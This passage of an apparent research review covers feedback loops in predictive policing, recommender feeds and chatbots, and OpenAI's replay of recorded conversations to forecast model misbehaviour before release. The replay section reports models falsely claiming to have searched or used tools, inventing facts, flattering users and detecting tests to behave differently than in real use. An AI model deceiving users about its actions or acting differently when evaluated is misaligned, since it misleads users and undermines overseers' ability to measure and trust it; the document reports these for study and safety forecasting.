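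The racial and ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when an analyst did. The numbers in the boxes were small, though, which makes a moderate difference between groups hard to detect. In the Southwest division, Black people accounted for 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, for example from 102 to 208 in Southwest, but the algorithm's boxes also contained more reported crime. Compared with the analyst's boxes, arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

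This trial does not refute the Oakland simulation. The trial's algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car thefts, so the additional arrests did not enter its data as arrests. Brantingham and colleagues, whose study Akpinar and colleagues attribute to researchers affiliated with PredPol, warn that the result may not apply to software that uses arrests or crimes over which police have more discretion. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts, whose maps may have had their own biases.

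The design was also limited as a test for feedback, because the two kinds of day alternated within the same division and the crimes from both went into the same records. If Monday's patrols distorted the data, the distortion would affect Tuesday's map, no matter who drew it. This interference, in which one experimental group influences the other, would hide a data loop if one existed.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring one step of the feedback loop. In November 2019 a large American jurisdiction changed the list of crimes that PredPol used, so officers received different boxes. The software kept calculating boxes based on the old list without showing them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes they never saw, while controlling for recent crime in each.

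Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. Calls about gunshots rose by about 0.6 and traffic incidents by about 0.8, though the traffic result was only marginally significant. The software learned from most of the serious crimes and from the gunshot calls, but not from traffic incidents. On these figures, patrols removed more records from the software's data than they added, so the feedback was dampening on balance. A program that learned from traffic stops would probably have had the reinforcing loop that Lum and Isaac described.

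Dampening feedback can also distort the program's predictions, as with the hospital readmissions described earlier. Akpinar and colleagues point out that the program may move patrols away from neighbourhoods where crime is low only because of the patrols.

Older evidence also suggests that the type of crime matters. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed their strategy. The response to policing is weaker for crimes with victims. Isaac also cites a study of 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which people reported household thefts. If the same relation held between neighbourhoods, the loop strength would be about 0.15 in percentage terms. For areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%,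 A's share of patrols would then fall only from 47.6% to about 47.2%. This is a rough indication, because a relation between whole cities may not hold between patrol boxes.

The reporting of some offences depends less on police presence than the reporting of others, and designers can use this difference. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports a controlled experiment in Pittsburgh that used such offences to select its hot spots, partly to avoid the feedback loop.

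None of these studies followed a complete feedback loop in a working police department, from prediction to patrol to new records to the next prediction. The jurisdiction Jabri studied did not record where its patrol cars went. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed more than 5.9 million real PredPol predictions and found persistent racial and income disparities between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. This is field evidence of unequal targeting, but old records or differences in reporting could produce the same pattern without feedback.

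### What carries over to other systems

Ensign and colleagues point out that hiring, lending and parole decisions have the same basic problem. An employer, for example, sees how well people work only if it hires them. Whether these systems would run away as the urn does depends on how they use the records.

The urn model has runaway feedback because it counts crimes without dividing by the number of patrols. A bank normally estimates defaults per loan, so lending more to a group doesn't in itself make that group look riskier. But like the police, the bank lacks information about places where it doesn't act. Suppose it lends only to groups that it expects to repay at least 90% of the time. If it expects 95% from a group whose true rate is 80%, it makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate. If it expects 80% and the true rate is 95%, it makes no loans and gets no repayment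 data from the group, so the mistake can last indefinitely.

A recommender can have either problem. It resembles the urn if it ranks videos by total clicks, and is closer to the bank if it ranks them by clicks per showing.

The developer of a new system should estimate how much of the next training set would exist regardless of what the model did, as residents' reports would. The developer also needs to know how much each action adds to the record and whether the action changes the outcome itself. The developer can't use the Oakland figure of 20% for these estimates, because it was invented for another product. Small trials or existing logs may supply real values.

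The correction for discovered crimes carries over more directly. It requires the system to act occasionally even where its prediction is unfavourable, for example by approving a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise reject. The system must also store the probability of each action with its result. The developer has to build this in before launch, because they can't tell from outcomes alone how likely the system was to observe them.

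## What recommender systems showed

A recommender chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees. On a service such as X (formerly Twitter), a model predicts how likely a user is to like or share each post, and a formula combines these predictions into a score. The service puts posts with high scores at the top of the feed, where people are most likely to notice them. It then records people's reactions and trains its next model on them.

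This is a data loop. There can also be a user loop if people come to like what they see or start following accounts they would not otherwise have found. The people who make posts and videos adapt too, by producing more of whatever ranks highly.

Researchers have studied feedback loops in recommender systems using the browsing records of hundreds of thousands of people and randomized experiments on real feeds. We can therefore compare the effects they found with those critics feared.

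### The forecast about extreme videos

In the best-known forecast, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times in 2018 that YouTube's recommendations seemed to lead viewers towards ever more extreme videos on any subject. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist material. The supposed cause was a reinforcing loop in which more extreme videos hold attention for longer, the model learns to recommend them, and viewers get used to them and want something more extreme.

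A feedback loop can make a viewer's taste more extreme only if the recommender responds to that taste with something more extreme and the viewer's taste then moves towards it. Most research on YouTube tests only the recommender's response.

Early support came from automated audits, in which researchers set up fake accounts, known as sock puppets, had them watch chosen videos, and recorded what the service recommended next. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, describe an audit by Haroon and colleagues that used 100,000 sock puppets. In that audit, YouTube recommended videos that matched the political leanings of accounts with partisan histories. Other audits found that watching videos about conspiracy theories or pseudoscience brought more recommendations of the same kind.

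The audits are good evidence that recommendations follow viewing history, but weaker evidence about people, because many of the accounts clicked on whatever YouTube recommended, which real viewers don't do. The results can also depend on arbitrary choices in the audit's design, such as whether an account is logged in and whether it watches each video to the end.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested auditing methods by simulating Twitter feeds for 6,363 accounts, using a ranking model trained on data from volunteers. The conclusions changed with the number of accounts a user followed and the length of each session. Across all users, the ranking could appear to favour politicians of the mainstream right, but when the researchers separated users by political leaning, it favoured posts close to each user's own views. The simulation contains no feedback loop, because it treats each feed as independent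 of the one before.

Some newer audits use AI agents. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), each agent uses the same account to browse both the ranked and the chronological feed on X, so differences between accounts don't affect the comparison. But an agent's activity in one feed may change what X shows it in the other.

### What people actually watched

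Homa Hosseinmardi and others compared the forecast with real viewing in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), using browsing records from more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. People's viewing did not become more extreme during a session, although it should have if recommendations pulled them towards extremes. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of the news audience. They also tended to visit websites with similar content, and often reached the videos without a recommendation.

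Browsing records contain what people clicked on but not what YouTube recommended to them, so a viewer who ignored ten extreme recommendations would leave the same record as one who received none. The records also showed that people who watched several highly partisan videos in a row later watched more of them, which could be due to the viewer or the recommender.

To separate the two, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) drew on the viewing histories of 125 real people, 93 of whom watched a lot of far-right content. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed only recommendations: one always took the top "up next" video, one picked at random from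 the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. In the researchers' regression, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.016 for random sidebar choices, on a scale where videos have a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, and it did not change as the bots watched more. It was wider after a burst of far-right videos, which suggests that the bursts reflect a change in the person's interests.

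These results are compatible with the audits. Partisan viewing brought partisan recommendations, but they were less partisan than the viewing that prompted them. In the worked examples' terms, the recommender's part of the loop has a strength between 0 and 1, so the loop should level off unless viewers respond by watching more partisan material than was recommended. A simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues, described in a later section, also reconciles the audits with the browsing records.

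Hosseinmardi and colleagues then measured how long past viewing keeps affecting recommendations. Bots with a far-right history switched to watching what a centrist had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of these videos, and a longer history made no difference. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after a long history, and still showed a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90.

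One objection is that the experiment came too late. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, and it said the changes cut watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Nobody outside the company can rebuild the earlier version, and the 2018 forecast might have been right about the recommender in use then. The browsing records partly address this objection, since they begin in 2016 and show no drift within sessions.

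A harder objection is that the people whose histories the bots copied had already been using YouTube, some of them perhaps for years. If recommendations helped form their tastes, the experiment's measure of personal preference includes that influence. The bots have no tastes, so the experiment can't test whether a recommendation changes anyone's mind.

### The 2020 election experiments

Measuring effects on people requires changing what they see. During the 2020 US election, Meta let outside academics do this with consenting Facebook and Instagram users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave a random group a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and compared it with a group that kept the usual ranking.

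*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the change reduced the share of Facebook content from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 48.1%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. People also spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or participation.

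Related experiments gave similar results. One removed reshared posts from the feeds of about 23,000 Facebook users. They saw far less political news, but their attitudes did not change (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Another cut content from like-minded sources by about a third and had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitude.

In the most recent of these studies, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform. However, users saw few of these posts to begin with. On Facebook, they made up about 3 of the 250 posts a user viewed each day, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Nearly 80% of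 this content went to 23% of Facebook users, and the estimates for the heaviest consumers are less precise.

The comparison groups were unusual too. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partway through the experiments. They estimate that these changes cut the untrustworthy share of news views by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, the share under ordinary ranking would have been only about 22% lower than in the chronological feed.

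The groups also interfered with each other. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) explains that people with a chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked feed and reshared. The experiment could therefore estimate what happens when one person leaves the ranked feed, but not what would happen if everyone did.

Some researchers think the effects were too small for these experiments to detect. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Cunningham calculates that the experiments put the effect on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one, below 0.03 standard deviations. Over 40 years this gap grew by 1.1 standard deviations in the US. Cunningham, who worked as a data scientist at Facebook and Twitter, guesses that the total effect of social media could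 be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure, because people use it for longer than an experiment lasts and it also affects their friends and family. If so, a measured effect just under 0.03 would mean a total effect of about 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

That multiplier is a rough judgement, and Cunningham himself doubts that social media explains most of the growth. Polarization had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and other countries have not seen a similar increase. But his argument shows that a null result from a short experiment on individuals is weak evidence against a slow effect on a whole society.

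### Turning the ranking on and off

Another possible reason for the null results is that the participants had used ranked feeds for years. If the ranking had already changed them, switching it off for three months might not change them back.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching feed ranking off and of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's cooperation. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching ranking on.

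| Outcome | Effect of turning ranking on (percentage points) | Effect of turning ranking off (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

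All the effects of turning the ranking on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and fewer posts from news organizations. Some people who switched to it began to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, so these people would have kept seeing the activists' posts after the ranking was turned off. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

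This is a user loop with memory, so taking a feature away from existing users measures only the part of its effect that reverses. To measure the whole effect, a developer has to give the feature to people who have never had it.

The main weakness is that the participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more often. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they can't rule out others, such as a stronger wish for control. The ranking moved some opinions to the right, but it didn't make people more polarized in either direction, which is the effect the earlier experiments tested for.

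Results can also depend on when the experiment takes place. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a switch to the chronological feed month by month and found that it increased engagement in about a third of the months. A seven-week trial covers only one or two of the modelled months.

### Changing the ranking itself

Newer experiments keep the ranked feed but change what it favours. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in X feeds, so they didn't need the company's permission. The experiment had 1,256 participants, according to The Decoder. After ten days, participants' feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale,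 warmer for those who saw fewer hostile posts and colder for those who saw more.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test that ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. For example, one ranking promoted constructive posts and demoted hostile ones, and another added news from a range of reliable outlets.

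Across the five rankings combined, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of that fall, the gap between feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it normally grows in two and a half years. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

This result is compatible with the null results from 2020, because an effect of 0.027 is within the limit of 0.03 that Cunningham derived from them. The earlier experiments may have missed an effect of about this size. Researchers on both sides of the argument can accept this estimate and still disagree about whether it matters. The effect is small compared with the forecast that viewers would slide towards extremism, but a platform could apply such a change to everyone and keep it indefinitely.

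Stray and colleagues argue that six months was long enough for users to settle into the new rankings, since they usually adjust to such changes in about three months. This argument applies only to viewers, because the people who make the posts had no reason to respond to a ranking that only a few thousand people saw.

### When publishers adapt

Facebook's 2018 change to its feed is the best-known case of a feedback loop through producers. That January, the company announced that the feed would favour posts that prompted interaction between people. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, the new score gave a post one point for a like, five for a reshare without added text and thirty for a substantial comment.

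People comment on things that make them angry, and publishers noticed. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts now did best and that his staff felt pressure to make them. Facebook's researchers also recorded that a Polish political party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. The negative posts then drew comments, which raised their scores.

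The evidence is testimony from people whose work depended on the feed, with no comparison group. Politics was also changing for other reasons, and Facebook denied that its ranking was the source of the divisions. But these people described the same mechanism, and they had made the change themselves.

Feed data alone can be misleading about what producers are doing. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), which covers feed updates in 2016 and 2021, describes a large and lasting shift in the political share of posts, even though the number of political posts barely changed. An analyst who saw only the share might conclude that political publishers had changed their output, when it was the amount of other content that had changed.

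An ordinary A/B test would probably miss an effect like the one in 2018. Suppose angry posts would reach 20% more people under a new ranking. If 1% of users have the new ranking during the test, a publisher who switches to angry posts gains only 0.2% in reach and may not notice. After full release, the gain is 20%. Even if some publishers did switch during the test, both groups of users would see their posts, so comparing the groups would hide much of the effect.

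### What carries over to chatbots

Chatbot developers also train on approval, and the most direct evidence for the comparison with recommender systems comes from this practice. After a GPT-4o update made the model flattering, OpenAI listed a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. This single incident supports the mechanism, but the update combined several changes, so it doesn't show how strong the mechanism is. The feed experiments also suggest that relying on a single measure of approval is risky. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, people spent more time on X under the new rankings but reported slightly worse experiences on social media overall.

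The findings about personalization probably apply to chatbots too, but there is less evidence for this. OpenAI said that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations had made flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. Researchers could study this by adapting the counterfactual bots so that several accounts hold the same conversations and then one starts expressing different views.

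Producers have a motive to adapt to chatbots too. Website owners want chatbots to cite them, and marketing firms sell advice on how to get cited. This is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't show how much the web has changed in response or whether those changes have affected later models.

The reassuring findings about YouTube are harder to apply to chatbots. YouTube's recommender can offer only existing videos, and the ones it recommended to heavy partisans were milder than the ones they chose themselves. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person and can keep developing an idea for as long as the conversation lasts. The YouTube experiments don't show whether a chatbot's answers would be milder than the user's own views.

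A recommender that retrains every day completes ten rounds of feedback in ten days, while a chatbot that retrains every three months takes two and a half years. Chatbot developers therefore have more time between rounds to notice a data loop. Feedback within a conversation has no such delay, because the model responds to the user's last message immediately.

Memory also makes YouTube's figure of 30 to 40 videos a poor guide for chatbots. A chatbot may store a belief that a user stated months ago and bring it up in an unrelated conversation. The user may also keep habits from those conversations, as people on X kept following the accounts they had followed earlier. Developers should therefore test a memory feature on new users, with and without it, before relying on a trial that switches it off for people who have had it for months.

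## Running the new model on recorded use

Most developers about to release a model have records of how people used the previous one. These records are closer to the new product than any analogue because they come from the same service and often from the same people. In replay, the developer runs the new model on the recorded inputs and studies its outputs.

### How OpenAI replays conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI runs an unreleased model on recorded ChatGPT conversations. Software first strips identifying details from recent conversations. The researchers then pick users' messages at random and delete everything that came after each one. The unreleased model writes the next reply. For example, if a user had asked when a shop closes, the new model answers the same question, and it may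 claim to have looked up the hours when it hasn't.

The researchers use an automated audit to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on their list. They add any they find, write a fixed grading instruction for each kind, and have another language model label the replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour. After release, they apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

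The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts cover only part of ChatGPT's use.

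Using real conversations also helps because models often recognize conventional tests. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all conventional test cases as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models working as agents and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations.

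### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's older test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. There were only 13 comparable cases in which the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%) and the older test in 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no violations in any model and so predicted no change.

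Across three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviours are about a hundred times as common as others whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for replay and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of the previous release, GPT-5.2.

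Williams and colleagues also compared replay directly with that simple forecast. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast is most useful, but in only 3 of the 9 cases where the rate changed less.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

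| Misbehaviour | Observed with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast from replay was that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. However, when the researchers later audited replayed conversations for GPT-5.1, the first model to show the behaviour, they found it, so OpenAI could have known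 about it before releasing that model.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes, though they were not strictly made before release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, when the model was already in use. The first set was also no more accurate than the previous release's rates.

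OpenAI reports that the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. Developers can't expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so they need other tests for rare but serious failures.

Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A new model may send a command that the old one never sent, so the log contains no result to return. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the results, giving it access to the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past results. They then showed a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI has since replayed more than 54,000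 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra in simulation and found about half as many signs of serious misaligned behaviour as with an earlier model, Sol.

### Replay with public conversations

Researchers outside an AI company usually can't see its logs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats.

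The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The researchers correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. An outside researcher would also lack the models' private reasoning, which the graders use to detect some kinds of deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

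WildChat is thus good enough for a rough comparison between models. The result also suggests that the inputs matter, since people used chatbots differently in 2023 and replaying their conversations made the forecasts worse. But WildChat's users were also a different group of people on a different website, so the extra error doesn't measure how much people's use of chatbots changed.

### What replay leaves out

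Replay shows what the new model does in situations that arose with the old one. The user who wrote the recorded message never sees the new reply, so they can't react by rating it, arguing with it or asking a different kind of question the next day. In the theory's terms, replay tests the new model on the distribution that the distribution map assigns to the old model. It is still a fixed-data test, although its inputs are much more realistic than those of most such tests.

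Suppose that 10% of the old model's replies are flattering, and that 14% of the new model's replies to the same messages are. Replay can measure this first rise of 4 percentage points if someone grades the replies for flattery. If later versions train on users' ratings, the total rise also depends on the loop strength, b, about which replay gives no information. The total approaches 4/(1 − b) points, which is 8 points if b is 0.5 and 20 if b is 0.8.

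Replay also omits the data loop, because nobody trains a successor on the new replies. It omits the outcome loop because the recorded outcomes all came after the old model's predictions, as with the past loans described earlier.

The replay also keeps part of each conversation fixed. If it begins at a user's tenth message, the nine earlier replies come from the old model. A more encouraging model might have led the same person to write a quite different tenth message. Williams and colleagues remark that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This is only weak evidence that feedback within conversations is small, because they report no figures and were estimating how often misbehaviour occurs, not how users change. The result also depends on how realistically the simulation continues the user's side, which is also a problem when language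 models play the user.

Two of the 20 misbehaviours are especially likely to involve a user loop, because they concern relationships and beliefs that can build up over time. One is encouraging emotional reliance, which the researchers observed at three times the forecast rate. The other is reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, which replay forecast at 3.1 cases per 100,000 and the researchers later observed at 5.2. Feedback would cause such underestimates, but so could a faulty simulation, and replay also underestimated ten other misbehaviours that have no obvious connection with users' habits.

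Williams and colleagues checked the forecasts against GPT-5.4's behaviour from 7 to 21 days after its release. A habit that takes three months to form could not have affected the result, so a forecast can score well and still miss a slow feedback loop.

### How much the conversations changed

OpenAI describes changes in users' inputs as "a major concern" for the method, especially if people adapt to what a new model can do. Williams and colleagues partly measured this effect once GPT-5.4 was in use. They replayed GPT-5.4 on two sets of openings (the recorded conversations up to the point where the model replies), one from conversations with GPT-5.2 and the other from conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the simulated environment were the same both times, so any difference in behaviour came from the openings or from chance. To measure the error due to the simulated environment,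 the researchers compared GPT-5.4's behaviour in the replay on its own openings with its real behaviour.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 replies to the old openings, in 30 when replayed on the new openings, and in 60 in real use. The change in openings accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 3. The two errors can also be in opposite directions and partly cancel.

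For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the simulation had been perfect, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for OpenAI's forecasts, since engineers can fix a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do.

It is a much less direct measure of user change. The openings from GPT-5.2 date from 11 December to 31 January, and those from GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. The first period includes the Christmas holidays, when students may have asked for less help with homework regardless of the model. The product also changed, because OpenAI updates ChatGPT's standing instructions and adds new tools. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. The change between models was larger only for the most variable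 misbehaviours. Product updates affected that comparison too.

The openings also include the model's own earlier replies. If GPT-5.4 writes longer answers, its openings will contain them, and this may change its behavior even if users write the same messages as before. A difference between the two sets therefore mixes changes in the users with changes in the model.

A small difference doesn't prove that users stayed the same. The effects of holidays and of users' adaptation to the new model could offset each other, or users could have changed in ways that none of the 20 grading instructions measure, such as asking for advice more often. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were also fairly similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well for a sudden jump in what a model can do.

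A developer could remove the effect of the season by taking both sets of openings from the same weeks, one from users who have the new model and one from users who still have the old one. That requires releasing the new model to some users first. OpenAI's comparison also requires a release, so it can improve the forecast for the next model but not for the current one.

### Recovering people's response from old logs

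Replay uses a log only as a set of inputs, so it leaves out how people respond to a model's outputs. A log can also contain evidence of their responses to the old model. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when a developer can recover this response without a new experiment.

Their method is to train a second model that predicts a person's outcome from the facts about that person and the old model's prediction for them. If the second model has learned the true effect of predictions, the developer can replace the old model's predictions with the new model's and see what outcomes to expect.

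This is difficult because most models are fixed functions of their inputs, so people with the same recorded facts always received the same prediction. Suppose a bank's old model predicted 8 percentage points of default risk for every $10,000 an applicant owed, or 16% for someone who owed $20,000, and borrowers defaulted at the predicted rates. At least three explanations fit these records perfectly, but they lead to different forecasts for a new model that predicts 8% for the people who owed $20,000.

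| Explanation | Defaults when the bank predicts 16% | Defaults when the bank predicts 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Debt adds 8 points per $10,000, and the prediction has no effect | 16% | 16% |
| Debt adds 4 points per $10,000, and the prediction adds half its own value | 16% | 12% |
| Only the prediction matters | 16% | 8% |

More records of the same kind can't distinguish between them, because debt and prediction always rise together. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, the effect can't be recovered when predictions are fixed without further assumptions. They describe three situations in which it can be.

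In the simplest case, the old predictions contained some randomness, for example because the developer had added noise to protect privacy. People with the same debt then received different predictions, and the developer can compare their outcomes. This works only for predictions that the old model had some chance of making. If it never gave a person with $20,000 of debt a prediction below 12%, the log contains no direct evidence about what would happen if such a person received a prediction of 8%.

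Evaluators can also recover the prediction's effect if the old model was more complicated than the real relation between facts and outcomes. Let x be the debt in tens of thousands of dollars. Suppose the model predicted 8x + x², and the records show a default rate of 8x + 0.5x². If the direct effect of debt is a straight line, the curved part of the default rate must come from the prediction. That part is half as large as the curved part of the prediction, so the prediction's effect is 0.5. This estimate depends on the direct effect being a straight line, which the records can't confirm.

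The third situation arises when the model's output takes only a few values, such as "approve" and "reject". An applicant just above the approval threshold and one just below it are almost identical but receive different outputs. If their outcomes differ sharply, the output probably caused the difference. Without further assumptions, this comparison shows the effect only near the threshold, and the effect may be different for applicants far from it.

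Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on American census data, to which they added an invented response to predictions. When the old predictions were a fixed linear function of the facts, including them made the forecasts worse, because the second model assigned the whole effect to them. In each of the three favourable situations, including them removed the extra error caused by switching models. The test shows that the method can recover a response of the assumed form, but not that real borrowers respond that way.

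The method covers outcome loops better than user loops. It assumes that the model doesn't change who applies or what their records contain, and that one person's prediction doesn't affect anyone else. It would miss borrowers who stop applying, or publishers who change what they write. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also advise using it for small updates, since a very different model's predictions would be further from those in the log. The method requires the old model's predictions to be stored alongside the outcomes, and few public datasets include both.

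### Adding noise to live predictions

If the old predictions contained no randomness, a developer can add some to the current model's predictions while preparing its successor. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes this for large systems in which many models use each other's outputs and nobody can list in advance every way one model affects another. At a search engine, for example, one model's score may affect where a page appears, which affects how many people click on it, which affects the scores of several other models.

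The developer adds a small amount of random noise to each prediction before the system uses it, and later checks whether the noise is related to the model's next predictions. Because the noise is random, it has no connection with trends, seasons or the quality of the item. If it affects later predictions, it must do so through feedback, and the developer doesn't need to know how that feedback reaches the model.

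Suppose the video service from the earlier examples predicts 10 minutes of watch time for each of four videos. It adds a minute to two randomly chosen predictions and subtracts a minute from the other two.

| Video | Noise | Prediction used | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 11 | 19 |
| B | +1 | 11 | 12 |
| C | −1 | 9 | 17 |
| D | −1 | 9 | 12 |

The next predictions average 15.5 minutes for A and B and 14.5 for C and D. A 2-minute difference in the noise led to a 1-minute difference in the next predictions, so the estimated loop strength is 1/2 = 0.5. With more varied noise, the developer would divide the covariance between the noise and the next predictions by the variance of the noise, which gives the same answer here.

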